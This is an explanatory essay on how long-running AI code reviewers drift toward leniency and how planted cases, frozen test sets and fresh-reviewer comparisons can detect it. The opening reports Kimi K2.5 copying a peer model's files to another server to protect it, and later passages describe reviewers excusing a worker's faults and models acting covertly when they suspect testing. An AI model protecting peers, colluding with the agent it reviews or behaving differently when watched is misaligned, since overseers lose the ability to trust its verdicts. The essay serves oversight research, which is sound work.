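The replication also examined how Kimi K2.5 reasoned when it protected a peer by copying the peer's model files to another server. In 99 per cent of the cases of misconduct, a second model judged that Kimi had recognised the conflict with its instructions and found a reason to go ahead. Anthropic's evaluator similarly explained away faults it had correctly identified.

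### A different model, less talk and firmer criteria

The obvious fix for the problems in Project Vend is to use a different model as the reviewer, which should work well against self-preference and self-attribution. A model from another developer would be safer than one related to the worker. It would probably also have caught some mistakes that Cash shared with Claudius, since a second reviewer helps most when its misses are independent of the first's. But Anthropic never ran the shop with a manager from another model family. Changing the model may also do little to reduce leniency towards a colleague, if AI critics are as lenient towards humans as towards other AIs.

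Limiting what the two agents say to each other seems more promising for that problem. Cash and Claudius had an open channel for discussing strategy and spent the night talking in it, which their work didn't require. The billing worker could instead submit each change on a form with fields for the code, the test results and any deletion, and the reviewer could return a verdict with a reason. The UK AI Security Institute's exercise suggests this could help, because the reviewer there missed far more violations when it also read the other model's reasoning.

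Limiting conversation between the reviewer and the worker has drawbacks. Anthropic's generator improved its applications because the evaluator explained in detail what was wrong, and a worker sometimes has information that a form has no field for. A company could use two reviewers, one that discusses problems with the worker and another that never talks to it and gives the final verdict. The second reviewer should see neither the discussion nor any praise of the worker's record.

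Explicit criteria help a reviewer hold its position. Anthropic's engineer found that Claude judged whether a page followed stated design principles more consistently than whether it was beautiful. In the shop, a compulsory procedure for checking prices and delivery times helped more than pressure from Cash. Andon Labs found that its agents made better decisions after reminders to make a profit and to consider whether a plan was feasible.

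The refunds and store credits show how narrow criteria can fail, though. A limit on discounts would still have let Cash make other concessions, whereas a limit on the total value of all concessions would have covered those too. For the billing reviewer, the equivalent is to count every change that enters the system without a working test, whether the reviewer called it an acceptance, an exemption or a temporary measure.

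If the project lead wants the worker's good record to count, the criteria in the mandate can also specify how much. For example, after 50 changes without a fault, the worker might be allowed to add tests for changes to internal reports within a day. It would lose that permission after one broken promise, and the permission would never extend to the tax tables. A program could keep the count, so the reviewer wouldn't have to decide for itself how far to trust the worker.

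## How could anyone tell that a reviewer has drifted?

The project lead could learn very little about drift from the share of changes that the billing reviewer accepts each day. In the Auto-review snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99 per cent. If Auto-review had begun approving every request without reading it, the approval rate would have risen by only one percentage point.

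Refusals are a more sensitive measure, but they are rare. If a reviewer refuses an average of seven requests in 720, about 8 per cent of batches of that size will contain three or fewer refusals by chance alone.

A lasting fall in refusals may also mean that the worker has improved. Suppose the billing reviewer never rejects a good change, and its refusals fall from 9 per cent of changes on day one to 4.5 per cent on day six. Two very different histories fit these figures:

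| | Changes that break a rule | Share of those that the reviewer catches | Changes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Day six, if the worker has improved | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Day six, if the reviewer has drifted | 10% | 45% | 4.5% |

Data on people who review AI-written code have the same problem. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 of these reviewers over seven months. Their approval rate for AI-written code rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second, and they wrote fewer comments on the code. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern best, but they couldn't rule out that the AI-written code had improved, because the developers of all four main agents updated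 them during the study.

The wording of the reviews may not reveal drift either. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approvals among 400 repeat reviewers, while four simple measures of the language in their comments showed no trend. An AI reviewer might also keep writing thorough-sounding reasons after its verdicts had changed.

### Planted cases during the run

Planted cases avoid the problem because the lead already knows the right answers. The software could take a real change to the billing code, remove its test, submit the change under the worker's name, and keep it from taking effect whatever the reviewer decides.

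Suppose the reviewer normally catches 90 per cent of untested changes. The lead plants 20 and investigates if the reviewer catches 15 or fewer. If $p$ is the reviewer's current catch rate, the chance of an alarm is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

| Current catch rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% |

This is a reasonable test for a large decline, but at two planted cases a day it takes the whole ten-day migration. It also works less well if the decline starts partway through. If the catch rate stays at 90 per cent for five days and then falls to 70 per cent, the chance of an alarm by day ten is only about 37 per cent. With ten planted cases a day, the lead could collect 20 results in two days. But if the worker submits 50 changes a day, one in six of the changes under review would be fake.

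Smaller tests are even less informative. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI audit initially found 10 of 12 planted defects. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its catch rate was 55 to 95 per cent, so the auditor could have been catching nearly all such defects or only slightly more than half.

Repeated versions of one fault add less information than different faults. If a set of $n$ cases consists of groups of $m$ similar ones, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the set is worth about

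$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Twenty cases made from five faults, with four versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, are worth only eight. This can change a study's conclusion. The planted-defect result in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, did not survive a correction for such clustering.

The lead should also plant defect-free changes, because a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free changes. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the defects. But the models that caught the most defects as reviewers also rejected the most defect-free changes.

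A reviewer may also reject a defective change for the wrong reason. In the same test, the AI reviewer rejected 46 defective changes, 44 of them because of the planted defect. Most of its objections to the supposedly sound changes pointed out real weaknesses, so somebody has to check those changes carefully before using them to measure false alarms.

Planted cases are practical in long-running systems. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes an automated software pipeline that uses such cases, called "canaries", and pauses when its quality measures decline. No first-tier canary got past the checks in 163 iterations. If each iteration had included one such canary, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1.8 per cent. These are Roy's own figures, and the checks improved during the run, so the record doesn't show that an unchanged reviewer stayed accurate.

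### The same cases on the first and last day

New planted cases may be harder on day six than on day one. To avoid this, the lead can choose a fixed set of cases before the migration, record the right answers, and have the reviewer judge all of them on the first and last day. The worker can't affect these cases, so any change in the results beyond random variation must come from the reviewer's side.

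Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used a frozen set of items that people had already rated to find out whether a change in quality scores came from the product or from the AI judge that scored it. The current judge regularly rescored these items. Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more generous Gemini 3.5 Flash, and average scores rose by no more than about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

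With 200 frozen items and one rescoring for every five ordinary items, Li's method detected the new judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 frozen items and one rescoring for every 20 ordinary items, it detected the new judge in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Even the better setup typically needed about 100 rescorings after the switch, so a frozen set of a dozen cases would probably miss a small change in the billing reviewer.

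Checking for a significant change after every new result is common, but it causes many false alarms because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for drift. Li found that it raised an alarm in 75 per cent of runs on the first dataset when nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets, and the lead could use a simple version of it for planted cases. The count starts at 1. A miss multiplies it by 3, because a reviewer with a 70 per cent catch rate is three times as likely to miss a case as one with a 90 per cent rate. A catch multiplies it by 7/9 for the corresponding reason. If the true catch rate is still 90 per cent, the average multiplier is

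$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{7}{9} = 1$$

The count then does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the lead checks it. Three misses at the start would take it to 27 and raise an alarm. If the catch rate had been 70 per cent from the start of the count, an alarm would take a little over 20 cases on average.

A reviewer kept for the whole run might remember its answers from day one and repeat them on day six. The software can prevent this by testing copies of the reviewer. On day one, it copies the reviewer's context window and notes, gives each frozen case to a separate copy, and then deletes the copies. On day six, it does the same with the reviewer's current context window and notes. The original reviewer never sees the cases, so the test also can't remind it of its rules.

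The copies must include the reviewer's history. Li's experiments changed the judge's model or prompt, but the billing lead also wants to know how six days of reviewing have affected the reviewer. Sending the frozen cases to the same model in an empty session would not show that.

The reviewer should also accept or reject each case instead of ranking the cases, because its standard can shift without changing the ranking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from people who compared answers by chatbots whose versions had not changed. In 14 pairs of chatbots that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger chatbot's share showed no trend in 2024. The billing reviewer might likewise accept both a tested change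 and an untested one while still preferring the tested one.

### A veteran and a fresh copy

On day six, the software could also give the tax-table change to two reviewers with the same model and mandate. One would be a copy of the current reviewer, with its full history, and the other would start with an empty context. If the copy accepts the change and the fresh reviewer rejects it, the history may be responsible.

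*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports a short version of this comparison. Twelve models judged code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and verdicts. Each model judged each item ten times under each condition. The most common verdict changed in 15.3 per cent of the comparisons overall, and in about 29 per cent of those on code review. The earlier exchanges had the most effect on items the models were already unsure about.

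The main experiment found no difference between 5 earlier verdicts and 50, although a follow-up with one small model did. Even 50 of these exchanges take only minutes, so the results can't show what happens over days. Some verdicts would also have changed by chance, especially on borderline items, so the lead should also compare two fresh reviewers to see how often they disagree by chance.

Disagreements that mostly go the same way are good evidence of drift, though a single disagreement proves little. Suppose the veteran and the fresh reviewer judge 40 cases and disagree on nine, with the veteran more lenient in eight of them. If the veteran's history made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

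When the two reviewers disagree, the veteran may be right, because it may remember the archive job from day two and object to a change that looks harmless to the fresh reviewer. The comparison is easiest to interpret when the mandate makes history irrelevant, as it does for an untested change. Both reviewers also need the current version of the mandate.

An experiment by Xu suggests that we can't avoid running a fresh reviewer by asking the long-running one what a fresh one would have decided. When monitors in the data-leak test had only one run and had to imagine the other, they scored 50.4 per cent, no better than guessing. When they had a real second run and used the same rule to compare the two, they scored 90 per cent.

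### Asking the reviewer to state its mandate

The lead could ask the reviewer on day six to state its two main rules. If the reviewer leaves one out, a summary has probably lost or weakened that rule, and the software should restore the original text.

A correct answer is much less informative, because the question tests whether the reviewer can recall its instructions, not whether it follows them. A reviewer with its instructions in the system prompt can copy them out and still accept the next untested change. In the stock-trading experiments, some models recognised the right goal but failed to pursue it. The question could also remind the reviewer of a rule it had been neglecting, so it too should go to a duplicate of the reviewer.

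### When the reviewer recognises a test

All of this assumes that the reviewer treats test cases like ordinary ones. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models distinguished records of tests from records of real use well above chance, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer. But the models knew what to look for, so the results don't show how often a reviewer would notice a planted case unprompted or behave differently because of it.

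Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

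Some clues that reveal a test are easy to avoid. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, the fake claims used to check an AI scorer had labels beginning with "SEED", which the scorer could read. Tests based on real records are harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes work that replays the start of real conversations and has a new model continue them. The models showed about as much awareness of being tested as they did in ordinary use. A real billing change with its test removed should also look more natural than an invented fault.

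The lead can also compare how often the reviewer mentions being tested when it handles planted cases and when it handles ordinary ones, as OpenAI did with tests and real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check. If the billing reviewer's reasoning mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of planted cases and 1 per cent of ordinary ones, its good results on the planted cases would be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary ones.

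A reviewer can recognise a planted change without mentioning it, so its verdicts on real work are a better check. For the rule that changes must be tested, a program can use the test log to find every real change that was accepted without a test. If the reviewer caught 90 per cent of the planted untested changes but only half of the real ones, it was probably treating the two kinds differently. For rules that require judgement, the lead would have to examine a random sample of accepted changes.

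### Finding the cause

Evidence that verdicts have changed doesn't show why. If the company has replaced the underlying model, for example, comparing a veteran with a fresh reviewer on day six won't reveal it, because both now use the new one. A third measurement solves this. The lead gives the same frozen set of untested changes to a fresh reviewer on day one, a fresh reviewer on day six, and a duplicate of the veteran on day six:

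| Fresh, day one | Fresh, day six | Veteran, day six | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 2% | Accepts 2% | Accepts 30% | The veteran's history |
| Accepts 2% | Accepts 30% | Accepts 30% | A change of model, mandate or software |
| Accepts 2% | Accepts 10% | Accepts 30% | Some of each |
| Accepts 30% | Accepts 30% | Accepts 30% | A poor reviewer from the start |

Ideally, the company would keep the same model version for the whole run. If it can't, it should test the new version on the frozen set before switching. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma seemed stricter, though not clearly so on ordinary proposals.

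The new Mistral model did worse. It gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed from one proposal to the next. When the old and new versions each picked the best 30 per cent of proposals, 59 per cent of the selection changed. On code, the new version was more lenient than the old one but could still tell good work from bad. A company therefore has to test a replacement model on the kind of work the model will review.

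Zhang and Yang propose auditing about 200 judgements before a company switches to a new version of the reviewer. If all the scores have moved together, the company can adjust its threshold. If the ranking has changed, it should judge the earlier work again with the new version. If the new version hardly distinguishes good work from bad, the company shouldn't use it.

If the veteran's history is responsible, the software can edit duplicates of the session and see which edit restores the original standard:

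- Replace the summarised mandate with the exact text.
- Remove the worker's explanations but keep its code and test results.
- Remove the reviewer's own earlier verdicts.
- Delete the reviewer's notes.

Each edit corresponds to a possible cause of drift. The software should replace whatever it removes with neutral text, since a shorter record could itself improve the reviewer's accuracy. The neutral text must not contain verdicts, because in Temkit's experiment even a history evenly split between positive and negative verdicts affected later ones.

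The lead could also show two duplicates of the reviewer the same code, one with the worker's original explanations and the other with explanations from a different model. If only the first accepts the untested change, something about this worker's messages is probably influencing it.

### When the standard is supposed to change

A reviewer may also judge differently than it did on day one because it has learned something. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in people when they asked nine practitioners to write checks for a program that used GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out well-known names in tweets. As the participants graded more outputs, they added criteria and reinterpreted existing ones, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. While grading, one participant discovered rules that weren't in the program's prompt.

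These sessions lasted about an hour and involved an old model, but the difficulty is general, because people often can't write a complete standard until they have seen what it will apply to. The billing lead might realise on day four that the test rule makes no sense for corrections to code comments. Changing the rule would then improve the mandate, and the reviewer should follow the new version.

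The reviewer may make the same discovery but has no authority to act on it. It can propose an exception and keep applying the old rule until the lead replies. The record of the mandate should therefore show who proposed each change and which cases it covers, as well as who approved it and when.

The frozen set needs the same kind of record. When the lead changes a rule, some of the right answers change with it, and the software should score each verdict against the mandate in force at the time. It should also keep the old answers so that the lead can compare the reviewer's verdicts from the first and last days on cases the revision didn't affect.

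The lead's own standard may also shift unintentionally. Individual voters in the study by Chen and colleagues became harsher towards the same chatbots over time. If the lead marked all the cases on day ten, using a stricter standard than on day one, a reviewer that hadn't changed would look lenient. The lead should therefore write the answers before the migration begins, and later mark a few of the old cases again without seeing the original answers.

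An AI model should not be the only check on those answers. Xu had two frontier models inspect an earlier version of the data-leak test, and both approved all 40 parts. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. This flaw invalidated three of the study's findings.

### An experiment that would settle most of the dispute

To find out whether long service causes drift, researchers would have to compare reviewers that run for several days with freshly started ones on the same kind of work. A suitable experiment could use ten-day software migrations and two models, A and B, whose versions stay fixed. Each model would review its own work in some runs and the other model's work in others. If each model did only one kind of review, a difference between same-model and different-model review might only show that one model is the better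 reviewer.

That gives four pairings of worker and reviewer. In half the runs of each pairing, one reviewer would stay for all ten days, and in the other half a fresh reviewer would judge each change. All reviewers would receive an exact copy of the current mandate. Otherwise, fresh reviewers might do better only because a summary had distorted the mandate for the reviewer that stayed.

Ten runs of each of the eight arrangements would make 80 runs. The number of runs matters because a few reviewers might fail badly while the rest stay accurate. If one lasting reviewer in ten collapsed, researchers would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one collapse in 20 runs, but only a 41 per cent chance in five.

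Every day, duplicates of each reviewer would judge 20 faulty changes and 20 sound ones, drawn at random from a large pool, for a total of 32,000 test verdicts. Preparing the pool would be manageable. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, a human expert needed about five minutes to check each pair of faulty and sound cases, so 200 pairs would take about 17 hours. Running 80 agents for ten days would cost far more.

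The main measure would be how much more the lasting reviewers slipped than the fresh ones. If $L$ and $F$ are the shares of faulty changes that lasting and fresh reviewers accept, it is

$$D = (L_{\text{late}} - L_{\text{early}}) - (F_{\text{late}} - F_{\text{early}})$$

If lasting reviewers rose from 2 to 14 per cent and fresh ones from 2 to 4 per cent, $D$ would be 10 percentage points. Researchers should report $D$ for each run as well as on average, and calculate the same figure for sound changes that reviewers wrongly reject.

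The workers would also need to produce some slow failures like the one that destroyed the old customer table. Planted changes that reviewers can judge one at a time would favour fresh reviewers, because a lasting reviewer couldn't use what it remembers. On day five, the principal would revise one rule, and on day seven the worker would falsely claim that the principal had revised another. A faithful reviewer should follow the real revision and question the false one.

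The software would have to log every failed or incomplete answer, because missing answers can distort the results. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reports an apparent difference between critics from the same model family and critics from different ones. But a measuring fault had removed some answers, mostly long ones from the same-family critic. After the researchers fixed the fault, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

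The possible results would favour different arrangements:

| Result on faulty changes | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Lasting reviewers slip no more than fresh ones | One reviewer for the whole run |
| Lasting reviewers slip only when they share a model with the worker | One lasting reviewer from a different model |
| Lasting reviewers slip with either worker | Fresh reviewers for rules that apply to single changes |
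| Fresh reviewers slip as much as lasting ones | A search for causes outside the reviewer's history |

A company would have good reason to use both kinds of reviewer if the lasting ones became lax about the test rule but were much better at connecting the changes behind a slow failure, such as the deletion of the customer table.
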